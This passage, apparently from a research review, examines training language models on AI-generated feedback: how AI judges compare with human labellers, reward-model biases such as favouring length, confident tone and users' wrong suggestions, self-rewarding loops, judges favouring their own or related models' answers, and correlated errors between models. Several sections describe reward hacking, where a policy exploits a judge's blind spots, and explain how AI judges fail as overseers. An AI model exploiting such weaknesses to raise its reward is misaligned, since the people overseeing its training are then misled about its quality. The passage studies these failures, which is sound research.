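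Neither people nor language models achieved much alone, and most of the benefit came from people who had tools and remained responsible for the verdict. In a second experiment, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the score by 0.4 points. This may also be chance, since the batches of data that the researchers compared could differ by up to 0.6 points. Guidelines written by a language model for each pair raised the gain to 1.1 points. The gain reached 3.2 points with the full procedure, in which annotators also used search engines and AI assistants and had code run to see whether it worked. Showing the language models similar pairs that people had already labelled also helped, adding 0.9 points.

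These scores are for reward models, and Lee and colleagues' results show that a reward model's score can be a poor guide to the policy trained with it. Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) did train policies in *PrivacyAlign*, a study of AI agents that write messages on a user's behalf with access to the user's emails, calendar and files. A message can fail by leaking something private or by omitting something the recipient needs. The researchers collected 3,516 annotations, including written reasons, from 599 people and trained three small open models.

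When one of these models judged its own training without help, the policy ended up worse than it started. The untrained models matched people's preferences only 43% to 52% of the time, with ties as a third option. The researchers then used the same model as a frozen judge and gave it people's comments on two other answers to the same prompt. With these comments, it was the best source of reward they tested. The share of messages that neither leaked nor omitted anything rose from 18.9% to 27.3% for one policy, from 13.3% to 28.1% for another, and from 19.1% to 32.6% for the third.

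This result does not establish that AI labels are worse in general, for two reasons. First, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro saw human annotations when they scored the finished policies, so the test relied partly on the information that had helped in training. Second, the judge that failed was a small model. On 60 answers that Tamber and colleagues carefully labelled themselves, GPT-5.5 without any annotations reached a Cohen's kappa (a relative of Fleiss' kappa, read on the same scale) of 0.59 for leaks, while the majority of their crowd workers reached 0.62. A strong judge was nearly as good as the crowd on this small sample, though other strong models did less well.

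*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports a smaller check, using blind comparisons of a policy before and after reinforcement learning. The majority verdict of four AI judges favoured the trained version in 63.3% of cases and the original in 13.3%. For the human majority, the figures were 50.7% and 8.7%. People called many more ties, but when they did choose, they favoured the trained version about 85% of the time, against 83% for the AI judges. People therefore agreed that the policy had improved, but saw a smaller improvement than the AI judges did. The human raters weren't experts, so they may have missed real differences.

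### What equal ratings can hide

A win rate near 50% means that people, on average, found two policies about equally good on the prompts they saw. It is weak evidence about rare failures. If AI labels introduce a serious fault that appears in one answer out of 10,000, a test of 2,000 answers has only an 18% chance of containing an example. If a rater sees one and marks it down, the win rate moves by 0.05 percentage points, which is too little to notice.

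Raters can also miss common faults. Lee and colleagues read some of the summaries and found that the policy trained on human labels sometimes invented plausible details. In one case it gave the author's age as 20, which the post neither stated nor implied. The policy trained on AI labels sometimes wrote run-on sentences. A follow-up on 70 examples found no significant difference in accuracy or coherence, so these patterns may not be typical. A hurried rater will spot a clumsy sentence more easily than an invented age. If the AI judge also misses invented details, training won't discourage them and the ratings won't reveal them.

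How Lee and colleagues chose which versions to test may have made the policy trained on AI labels and the one trained on human labels look more alike. Each training run produces many versions of a policy. The researchers shortlisted four from each run by reward, then picked one using a language model's comparisons and their own reading of about a dozen examples. People therefore rated only versions selected partly by an AI judge's comparisons, even for the policy trained on human labels.

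Average ratings on everyday tasks are still useful evidence about those tasks. For medicine, law and employment, Lee and colleagues recommend treating trained human experts as the gold standard.

### Noise and bias

By Condorcet's jury theorem, the majority vote of a group of human labellers can be more accurate than an AI judge that is better than any one of them. If each labeller picks the better answer 70% of the time and errs independently, a majority vote is right about 78% of the time with three labellers, 84% with five, 87% with seven and 92% with eleven. An AI judge that is always wrong on the same 15% of cases stays at 85% accuracy, however many times a developer asks it.

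A real AI judge's verdict can vary, because the model can reason differently each time. Averaging several verdicts doesn't reliably help. Bai and colleagues got a small improvement by averaging over five written chains of reasoning. Lee and colleagues averaged over 16 and found that agreement with people fell from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%, depending on how much randomness they allowed.

Human errors aren't independent either. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes the usual assumption behind reward models, which is that each label is a random draw from the whole population's preferences. On that assumption, more labels give a better estimate of what the population prefers, but they don't correct the error if most people prefer the worse answer.

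An example shows how much this matters. Suppose the average labeller is still right 70% of the time, but the cases are of two kinds. On 80% of them, each labeller is right 80% of the time. On the other 20%, something misleading, such as a confident tone, draws people to the worse answer, and each labeller is right only 30% of the time. The average is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 30% = 70%. A majority of eleven now gets about 99% of the straightforward cases right but only 8% of the misleading ones, or 81% overall, which is below the judge's 85%. A thousand labellers would do no better, because the majority would get nearly all of the misleading cases wrong.

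With these invented figures, the crowd beats the judge by seven points or loses by four, depending only on how people's errors are distributed. The distribution of the judge's errors also matters. Comparing the two sets of labels will reveal many of the mistakes if the judge and people make them on different cases, but if they make them on the same cases, the labels will agree and nobody will have a reason to check them.

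Bias is also worse than noise in training, because random errors don't consistently reward any particular kind of answer. If most of the judge's 15% error rate comes from mistaking vague answers for good ones, the policy can raise its reward by writing more of those answers (a form of reward hacking). The judge's error rate will then rise above 15%, even though the judge hasn't changed.

### Which biases have researchers measured?

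To isolate such biases, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, made pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature. A language model rewrote an answer to add the feature, for instance by making it longer or turning a sentence into a numbered list. It then rewrote the result to remove the feature, so that both versions had been rewritten. Three people chose between the answers in each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the choices of four reward models and three large models acting as judges.

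The models picked the more structured answer 89.5% of the time and the wordier one 60.1% of the time, but they disagreed with people less about structure than about wordiness. Miscalibration, the share of pairs on which a model and the human majority choose differently, was only about 15% for structure among the reward models, because people liked lists too. For jargon and vagueness it was above 50%, so choosing at random would have matched people more often. The large models used as judges preferred flattering answers about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with roughly 50% for people.

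Agreement between people and models doesn't prove that lists are better. This may be one of the cases where both share a weakness, and this method can't distinguish a shared weakness from a correct judgement.

Human labels seem to have contributed to the problem. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs for the reward models, annotators had chosen the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one answer was structured, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one had jargon. The reward models favoured such features much more strongly. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced the average miscalibration from 39.4% to 32.5% by adding training pairs in which the answer with the exaggerated feature lost, but the models' choices still differed from people's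 on about a third of the pairs.

Trying to remove a bias from a reward model can create the opposite bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, which Liu, Zeng and colleagues had built with extensive human checking. They used school mathematics problems, where a correct answer can be made longer without becoming wrong. The oldest model favoured longer answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that bias, favoured shorter answers and sometimes preferred a shorter wrong answer to a long correct one.

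The reward models also gave lower scores to answers that expressed doubt. When the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated without a hedge. A policy trained on such rewards would learn to sound certain whether or not it had good reason to be.

Fein and colleagues then took questions that each reward model could answer correctly without help and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models favoured the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. The three lowest rates came from Skywork models, so careful curation may have helped, but it didn't solve the problem.

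Some of these faults are fairly easy to reduce. The researchers found a direction in the reward model's internal activity that corresponded to length, hedging or answer position, and subtracted it. This weakened the bias and lowered average accuracy on a general benchmark by at most 0.8 percentage points. Agreement with the user was harder to remove. Every change that made a reward model less likely to accept a wrong suggestion also made it less likely to accept a right one, or made something else worse.

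## How can a model learn anything from its own verdicts?

When a model judges its own answers and trains on the verdicts, no outside information enters. Under the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, processing a message can't add information about its source. In *Why Does RLAIF Work At All?*, Young (2026) asks why a model would write a harmful answer if it could already tell the answer was harmful, and argues that if it couldn't tell, its verdict should be useless for training. Yet Lee and colleagues' policy improved even when the judge was the same checkpoint the policy had started from.

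Ordinary RLHF raises a similar puzzle. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that fitting a reward model to human labels can only lose information compared with training the policy on those labels directly, yet the two-stage method gives the strongest results. They find most support for the explanation that a reward model is often simpler to learn than a policy. Reinforcement learning then has to search only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward model, so it needs less data.

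The inequality limits the amount of information, but not how easy it is to use. The clues of a Sudoku puzzle already fix its solution, so the completed grid adds no information, but completing the grid is much harder than checking it. Someone who could check grids but not solve them could make many guesses and study the ones that passed. Self-judging can work in roughly this way if the model recognises good answers more reliably than it produces them.

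### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, use the term sharpening for a process in which a model scores its own responses and training makes the highest-scoring ones more probable. Their theory uses the simplest possible score, the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to a whole response. The model can learn from this score because it writes one word or word fragment at a time and can miss the response that is most probable as a whole. Finding that response can be extremely hard, while calculating the probability of a given response is easy.

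Under the usual training objective, where τ sets the penalty for leaving the starting model, the best policy for this score raises every starting probability to the power 1 + 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose a model gives the right answer 50% of the time and two wrong answers 30% and 20% of the time. If τ is 0.5, the power is 3, and the right answer's share rises to 78%. But if the right answer is the one that started at 30%, its share falls to 17%, and the wrong answer that started at 50% rises to 78%. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) finds the same pattern for a family of rewards based on a model's confidence or on agreement among its answers, which help when the model's initial confidence tracks correctness.

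Huang and colleagues tested this by drawing 50 responses to each question, keeping the most probable one and fine-tuning the model on it. The accuracy of Phi3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, rose by about 19% on competition mathematics, 12% on logic puzzles and 2% on school mathematics, relative to its usual answers. These figures somewhat overstate the gains, because the researchers picked combinations of model and task that had looked promising and reported the best checkpoint of each run. When they selected responses without training the model, drawing more responses sometimes lowered accuracy. Some models' probabilities were a poor guide to correctness, and in other cases the most probable responses were short ones that skipped the step-by-step reasoning.

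The model must also produce a response before it can reward it. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples needed grows with the average of 1/p, where p is the starting model's probability of writing the response it would rate highest. If p is 10%, a batch of 50 samples will almost certainly contain that response. If p is 0.1%, the chance is about 5%. Algorithms that deliberately explore unusual responses can avoid this dependence on 1/p for some kinds of model.

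### Measuring the gap

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured how much a model could gain from its own verdicts. Its measure, the generation-verification gap, is the accuracy of the answers a model keeps after filtering its own output, minus the accuracy before filtering. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time and, as a judge, accepts 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it keeps 32 right ones and 24 wrong ones, so accuracy rises to 57% and the gap is 17 points. If it accepted 80% of its wrong answers as well, accuracy would stay at 40% and the gap would be zero.

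With nearly every method of judging, the smallest models tested had no positive gap on mathematics, even though they solved some of the problems. For larger models, the gap as a share of the remaining room for improvement grew with the computing power used in pretraining, at least with the more reliable ways of judging. On small Sudoku puzzles, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 was right 9% of the time, and filtering added 17 percentage points. The smaller versions gained nothing, although checking a Sudoku grid is easy in theory. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the size at which self-judging starts to help may have changed.

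On trivia questions, the gap was less than one point at every size of Qwen-2, including the largest, which answered 41% of them correctly. Song and colleagues suggest that a model's training data either included the fact or didn't, so asking the model to check its answer adds little.

More recent experiments complicate that explanation. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught eight open models 150 invented facts, such as the name of a drug that cures a fictional disease. All the models learned to confirm a fact before they could produce it. The gap usually closed once they had seen the fact often enough, so it exists only for facts that a model has partly learned. OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern on share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. Perhaps few of Song and colleagues' trivia questions tested partly learned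 facts. The tests also differed, since Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong answers themselves, and a model may find it harder to reject one of its own.

Davidson and colleagues then changed the facts and continued training. The models gave the new answer when asked the question, but often confirmed both the old and new answers when asked to check them. Such a judge can't tell current information from outdated information.

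### An account for values

No answer key exists for whether a reply is harmless or considerate. Young proposes the latent value hypothesis to explain how a model can learn from its own verdicts in such cases. According to this hypothesis, the model forms an internal representation of harm because pretraining text contains a lot of ethical debate and content moderation, but it makes little use of this representation when predicting the next word. A principle in the judge's instructions leads the model to use the representation in its verdicts, and training on those verdicts connects the representation to what the model writes.

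Young supports this with research by Arditi and colleagues, who found that a single direction in the internal activity of 13 chat models controlled whether they refused a request. Removing it stopped the models from refusing, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests. The direction was present even in models without safety training. This suggests that safety training can build on something already in the model, although a direction that triggers refusal need not be a good measure of harm.

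The formal version represents each answer, together with its prompt, by a list of numbers h. The dot products below are weighted sums of those numbers:

true safety = h · v* + noise

log-probability under the starting policy = h · w + a term that depends only on the prompt

judge's score = h · v_c

Here v* is the direction of true safety, w is the direction the model favours by default, and v_c is the direction that the constitution activates. The judge's scores become preferences through the Bradley-Terry formula. Training on those preferences changes the policy's direction from w to w + λv_c, where λ is 1/τ, so a weaker penalty for leaving the starting model allows a larger shift. For small λ, average safety changes by approximately

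λ × (v_c · Σv*)

where Σ records how the numbers in h vary together across the policy's answers. If they vary equally and independently, training improves safety whenever v_c · v* is positive, meaning that the judge's direction points at least slightly towards true safety.

Young gives an example with two numbers, in which the first measures safety and the second measures everything else, so v* = (1, 0). The default direction, w = (0.1, 0.995), has an alignment of only 0.10 with v* (1 would be perfect). A good constitution activates v_c = (0.95, 0.31). With λ = 1, adding this to w gives (1.05, 1.305). Rescaled to length 1, the new direction is (0.63, 0.78), so alignment rises to about 0.63. If a bad constitution activates (−0.8, 0.6) instead, the sum is (−0.7, 1.595), which rescales to (−0.40, 0.92). Alignment is then −0.40, and the policy favours unsafe answers.

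More training under the good constitution would bring alignment closer to 0.95 but never above it, because 0.95 is the constitution's own alignment with v*.

The paper's abstract says that RLAIF helps when the constitution's direction correlates with true values better than the default direction does, but the theorem requires only a positive correlation. A constitution can meet the theorem's condition without meeting the abstract's. Suppose a weak constitution activates the direction (0.05, 0.999), which is less aligned with safety than the default. Adding it to the default gives (0.15, 1.994). The safety component rises from 0.10 to 0.15, so average safety improves slightly. But the alignment of the rescaled direction falls from 0.10 to about 0.075, because the other component has grown faster. Average safety can therefore rise while safety makes up a smaller part of what the policy favours.

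Young's ceiling depends on ρ, the correlation between true safety and the part of it that h captures. When choosing between two answers, even a perfect constitution falls short of a perfect judge by

(1 − ρ) × σ / √π

where σ is the standard deviation of true safety. If ρ is 0.8, a perfect judge gains 0.56σ over choosing at random, and the best constitution gains 0.45σ. Further labels from the same model can't recover the difference. The proof covers a choice between two answers and assumes normally distributed noise. Young says the extension to whole policies follows by standard arguments but doesn't give them.

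If larger models represent values better, the ceiling should rise with model size. Young says Lee and colleagues' comparison of judges supports this, because alignment quality dropped by 4% and then another 11% as the judge got smaller. But those figures match the fall in the judge's agreement with human labellers, not in the quality of the trained policies, so they are weak evidence that a larger judge produces a safer policy.

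### Which assumptions carry the result?

That bad constitutions exist follows from the assumption that some wording activates a direction opposed to safety. This assumption is plausible because pretraining text includes forums that endorse manipulation and violence. Young warns that such a constitution need not look malicious, and that one stressing authenticity or "not being preachy" might have this effect. However, Young ran no experiments, and the theory gives no way to predict from a constitution's wording which direction it will activate.

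Young's explanation of why good constitutions work also assumes much of what it is meant to explain. Young assumes that only a small fraction of pretraining text concerns values, so the default direction barely points towards them, and that a constitution with direct questions about values has an alignment close to 1. These assumptions directly imply a large gap between judging and writing. A developer would most want to know whether real constitutions have an alignment close to 1.

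The assumption about noise is probably the most doubtful, or at least the one that matters most for training. Under it, the aspects of safety that h misses average out to zero whatever the policy learns to write, which rules out reward hacking that exploits what the judge misses. If the missed harms are concentrated in answers the judge rates highly, average safety can fall even though v_c · v* is positive. Young acknowledges that the analysis leaves out reward hacking and other problems that arise during training.

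The linearity assumption is less essential. In an appendix, Young replaces the linear measure of safety with a smooth curve, and training still helps as long as true safety and the judge's score rise together across the starting policy's answers. But the result fails for qualities an answer can have too much of, such as formality or assertiveness. If the ideal is in the middle, a constitution that asks for more assertiveness improves timid answers and worsens pushy ones. With several values, a constitution may improve one and damage another, and if the values conflict strongly enough, no constitution improves them all.

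The theorem also covers only one small step of training with a fixed judge. Young leaves open the case of repeated self-judging, where the same constitution might activate a different direction each time the model changes.

### Self-rewarding training

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) tried repeated self-judging with Meta's Llama 2 70B in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They first fine-tuned it on 3,200 answers written by people and 1,630 judgements written by a model. They had kept only the judgements whose scores agreed with human rankings.

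The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each answer three times on a five-point scale. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores became a preference pair, and the researchers trained the model on these pairs with DPO. The updated model wrote and judged the answers for the next round.

GPT-4 compared the model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The model won 9.9% of the comparisons before training on its own verdicts, 15.4% after one round and 20.4% after two. The researchers also made blind comparisons on 50 prompts and found a similar trend. But the average answer more than doubled in length, which may explain some of the gain, since judges often favour longer answers. The model did not improve at mathematics or logical reasoning on the main test. On Natural Questions, the trivia collection on which Song and colleagues found almost no gap, its accuracy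 fell from 35.5% to 31.9%.

Self-judging also made the model a slightly better judge. Its agreement with human rankings rose from 65.1% to 78.7% with the judging examples, and then to 81.7% after two rounds of self-judging. So most of the improvement came from the examples, which had been filtered using human rankings.

The training loop also relied on other models. A separate Llama chat model wrote the new prompts, and Yuan and colleagues used Claude 2, an Anthropic model, to decide when to stop each round of training. They expected the gains to level off in realistic settings and ran no safety evaluation.

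### Judging the judgements

Yuan and colleagues' loop trained the model's answers directly but improved its judging only as a side effect. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), by researchers at Meta and two American universities, gave the same model a third role as meta-judge. The model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, wrote seven answers to each prompt and judged each answer 11 times. For the answer whose scores varied most, the meta-judge compared the judgements in pairs and picked the better one. The researchers trained the model on both its preferred answers and its preferred judgements. They also favoured shorter answers when scores were close, which kept length roughly stable.

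The table shows the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for length, with a GPT-4 model as the judge. Both versions started from the same fine-tuned model, which won 25.5% of the time.

| Round | Self-rewarding | With meta-judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% |
| 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% |
| 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% |

Plain self-rewarding had nearly levelled off by the fourth round. The version with the meta-judge was still improving, but the researchers had stopped training its judging after the second round because the meta-judge had developed strong biases. When two judgements gave different scores, the meta-judge chose the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% of the time in the second. The average score the judge gave rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to distinguish good answers from better ones.

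It is also unclear how much the meta-judge improved the judging. When the model picked its own best and worst answers, GPT-4 agreed 64.5% of the time after four rounds, compared with 64.4% for plain self-rewarding. On pairs that GPT-4 had selected, agreement was 57.4% with the meta-judge and 53.0% for plain self-rewarding, but it had been 56.0% before any of this training. Agreement with human rankings rose at first, but the gain then faded.

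The meta-judge's verdicts also come from the model, so adding a meta-judge leaves open the question of who checks it. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, identifies the verifier as the common bottleneck in such methods, since scores can rise while accuracy stays the same. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) responds to the weak results in mathematics by having the model judge individual steps of a solution. Self-judging can work very well on easier problems. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) raised a small model's accuracy on school mathematics from about 30% to over 90% without giving it the answers, but accuracy collapsed when they trained it for much longer.

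### Why the loop can't detect a mistaken aim

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that when a model is repeatedly trained on its own judgements, the effect of a poor starting model fades exponentially over the rounds. But the theorem guarantees only that the model will come to agree with itself, because the reward is the model's own log-probability, as in Huang and colleagues' theory. A round counts as a failure when the model gives its own favourite answer no more than half of the probability, so a model that becomes certain of a wrong answer counts as a success.

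Young's equations have the same limit. They use v*, the direction of true safety, to measure whether training helped, but the training itself doesn't depend on it. The policy's answers depend on w, and the verdicts depend on v_c. If v* pointed the opposite way, the model would write the same answers, give the same verdicts and go through the same updates. Its scores would rise just as steadily, so nothing inside the loop could distinguish the two cases.

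Self-judging can still correct a bad habit if the model has learned to recognise the habit as bad. A model that flatters users by default may recognise flattery when it judges responses against a principle that mentions it, and training on those verdicts can then reduce the flattery. But if the verdicts rest on a mistaken idea of what is good, training will reinforce the mistake. Young therefore expects human feedback to remain necessary for new ethical dilemmas, culture-specific norms and values that have changed since the pretraining text was written.

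## Is an AI judge independent of the model it judges?

A developer worried that a model judging its own answers will reinforce its mistakes can use another model as the judge. This helps only if the second model makes different mistakes. If both models have learned the same falsehood, the judge will accept answers that repeat it. Two models' errors are independent if an error by one on some item doesn't make an error by the other more likely. By that standard, AI judges usually aren't independent of the models they judge, and choosing a judge from another company helps less than one might expect.

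### When a judge meets its own answers

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs higher than their quality warrants. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, examined whether it arises because models recognise their own writing. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles, then asked each model which of two summaries was better and, separately, which one it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time. Training on 500 articles raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 above 90%, and their self-preference increased as they got better at recognising their own summaries. The researchers acknowledged that this correlation doesn't prove recognition causes the preference.

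A model may also prefer its own answer because that answer is better. To rule this out, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared answers of roughly equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 prompts, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer out of ten. The researchers treated two answers as equal if their scores were within a quarter of a point. Each model then chose between its own answer and an equal one, shown in both orders, and a choice counted only if it was the same both times. The researchers measured how often each model consistently chose its own answer, then subtracted how often it consistently chose a designated answer when both came from other models.

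LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74.1% of these near-ties, against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in only 19.3%, against a baseline of 42.2%. Seventeen of the 20 models showed a significant bias, eight towards their own answers and nine towards others'. A model's fairness had no clear relation to the quality of its answers or to its skill at telling good answers from clearly worse ones, so a developer can't assume that a stronger judge will be fairer.

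In this study, answers count as equal in quality if two AI models, GPT-5 and Gemini, judge them equal. If those models overrate Claude's answers, Claude will look biased against itself. Three human experts agreed with the equal-or-unequal classification on 79.8% of deliberately difficult pairs, which is reassuring but does not rule out this effect. Yang and colleagues also reduced the bias by 31.5% on average in four models that favoured themselves. They had each model choose separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority of the five choices.

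Self-preference is justified, and so harmless, when the judge's own answer is better, but harmful when the other answer is better. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that even harmful self-preference often isn't favouritism. A judge that got a question wrong will probably struggle to judge other answers to it, and may choose its own wrong answer because it is uncertain. To test this, the researchers replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer and had the judge choose again.

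On average, this control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 65.4% and other models' wrong answers about 42%, so about 23 points were due to the answer being its own. The difference was only 0.3 points for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and the remaining bias was often larger in bigger models. On the summarisation task that Panickssery and colleagues had used, GPT-4 was less likely to vote for its own inferior summary than for another model's. GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior.

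The 89.6% still matters for training, because a judge that accepts a wrong answer rewards it, even if it does so out of uncertainty. Using a judge that can answer the question might fix that kind of error, but hiding who wrote the answer won't.

### Why disguising the author isn't enough

Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried to remove a judge's bias towards its own answers by making them harder for it to recognise. Five models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages, gave their reasons, and then compared their answers with the other models' answers. DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own answer in 73% of comparisons, but that answer was better in only 66%.

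When the researchers replaced just two words of a judge's answer with synonyms, the judges recognised their own answers less often and chose their own wrong answers less often. Human raters found the altered answers as good as the originals, so the synonyms hadn't made the answers worse.

Mahbub and Feng next had the judge paraphrase the competing answer, to remove the remaining differences in style. They expected self-preference to fall further, but both self-preference and self-recognition rose. When the styles matched, the judge chose the answer it agreed with, which was usually its own. Rewording an answer cannot remove this part of the bias without changing what the answer claims, because the judge has to assess correctness using the same beliefs that produced its own answer.

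In self-judging, a false belief shared by the policy and the judge is probably a larger problem than the judge's general preference for its own writing. In self-rewarding training, both answers in a pair come from the policy, so that general preference cancels out, but the judge will still prefer whichever answer expresses the false belief.

### Related models

An AI judge's self-preference can extend to related models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), a study of judges that read images as well as text, found that models built on Alibaba's Qwen favoured one another in nine of 12 pairings.

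A judge can also favour a model trained on the outputs of models related to the judge. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of a small model, Mistral 7B, on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge these "students" against each other.

The leakage score measures how far a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average rate the two judges give that student. If GPT-4o gives its student a 60% win rate and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o's rate is 20% higher than that. The score is the average of this excess for the two judges. It was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini but about zero for GPT-4o and Llama, so leakage doesn't occur with every pair of judges.

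Li and colleagues then varied the relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training data, using GPT-4o and Gemini.

| Who wrote the student's training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's outputs | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| A model from the same series as the judge | 8.9% |
| A model from another series by the same company | 2.8% |

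The last figure may understate the bias because the judges were older models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. A judge that often chooses at random will show little preference for any model.

The judges were no better than chance at recognising their students' work, but a small text classifier could tell which of the three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time. The students had evidently picked up habits that the judges rewarded without identifying the source, so asking a judge whether it recognises the author is a poor test for this bias. In a later run, rewriting the answers to remove their style or formatting roughly halved the score for GPT-4o and Gemini.

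These students learned by imitating whole answers. In the experiment closest to RLAIF, the students instead trained with DPO on preference labels from GPT-4o and Gemini, and the score was only 5.2%. A label carries far less of the judge's style than a full answer. This result is somewhat reassuring for developers who use AI only for labels, but it comes from a single pair of judges and one small student. Many developers also use AI to write the answers they train on. A separate question is whether related models can also pass on hidden traits through training data.

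Leakage distorts tests as well as training. GPT-4 was often the judge in Sharma, Keh and colleagues' comparison, so leakage probably favoured the models that had imitated GPT-4, perhaps substantially.

### Unrelated models

To find out whether judges also favour models they have no family connection with, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, needed a measure of how similarly two models err. Simple agreement won't do, because two excellent models agree on most questions merely by being right. Their measure corrects for this:

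similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that both models would pick the same option if each sampled its answer from the probabilities it assigns to the options. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies as the pair, if their errors were spread evenly over the wrong options. Suppose two models each get 70% of four-option questions right. By chance, both are right 49% of the time and choose the same wrong option 3% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 / 3), which makes 52%. If they actually agree on 76% of the questions, their similarity is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.5. A similarity of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement.

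Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models to difficult questions, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, and the correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84. Some of the higher scores were deserved, since more accurate models also tend to be more similar to a good judge. After the researchers accounted for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, a large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as right and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the small Qwen model scored lower on the multiple-choice version of the questions (41%, compared with 51% for the Llama model).

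Goel and colleagues also grouped 130 models into five bands of accuracy and compared only pairs from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. If this trend continues, a developer who upgrades both policy and judge will get a judge that errs less often but is more likely to miss the errors the policy still makes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same trend by measuring something simpler, how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The rate was 60% for 71 models on four-option questions, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a harder test with 349 models, it was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. The rate was higher for models that shared a developer or underlying architecture, but it was also higher for accurate models that shared neither.

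Kim and colleagues also show how this affects a judge that uses its own answers as the answer key. The judge marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake, which inflated the scores of weaker models, especially models related to it. It scored stronger models too low because it rejected correct answers to questions it had got wrong. A policy that has become more accurate than its judge can therefore lose reward for correct answers.

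### Are the questions just hard?

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), one of whom was also Kim's co-author, later challenged this kind of result in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. They point out that two models can fail on the same questions simply because those questions are hard. When they reanalysed the data with a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty, much of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

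Correlated forecasting errors can make models look less independent than they are. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events, where the error is the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). But two forecasters who gave every event a 50% chance would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they had never shared a source. The same outcome is subtracted from every forecast, so a surprising outcome shifts all the errors in the same direction.

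Adjusting for question difficulty can also hide real dependence between models. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models appeared almost unrelated, because a question they all missed counted as a hard one. Their correlation reappeared once the analysis included other companies' models. If all available models share a blind spot, this method will attribute it to the difficulty of the question.

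Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, provide some evidence that item difficulty doesn't fully explain why models' errors are correlated. They measured how hard each item was for a group of small open models and adjusted for that. After the adjustment, the average correlation between the errors of six leading models hardly changed on one dataset (from 0.465 to 0.467) and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. This evidence isn't conclusive, because what is hard for small models may differ from what is hard for large ones.

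It is also unclear why models make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* suggests overlapping training data, similar RLHF and similar architectures. Hossain and colleagues tested one possible cause by training three small models with reinforcement learning, and the correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153. So that kind of training doesn't seem to be enough on its own to make errors more alike.

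The number of wrong answers that get through depends on how often the judges err together, whatever the cause, though the cause does matter for choosing a remedy.

### What a second judge adds

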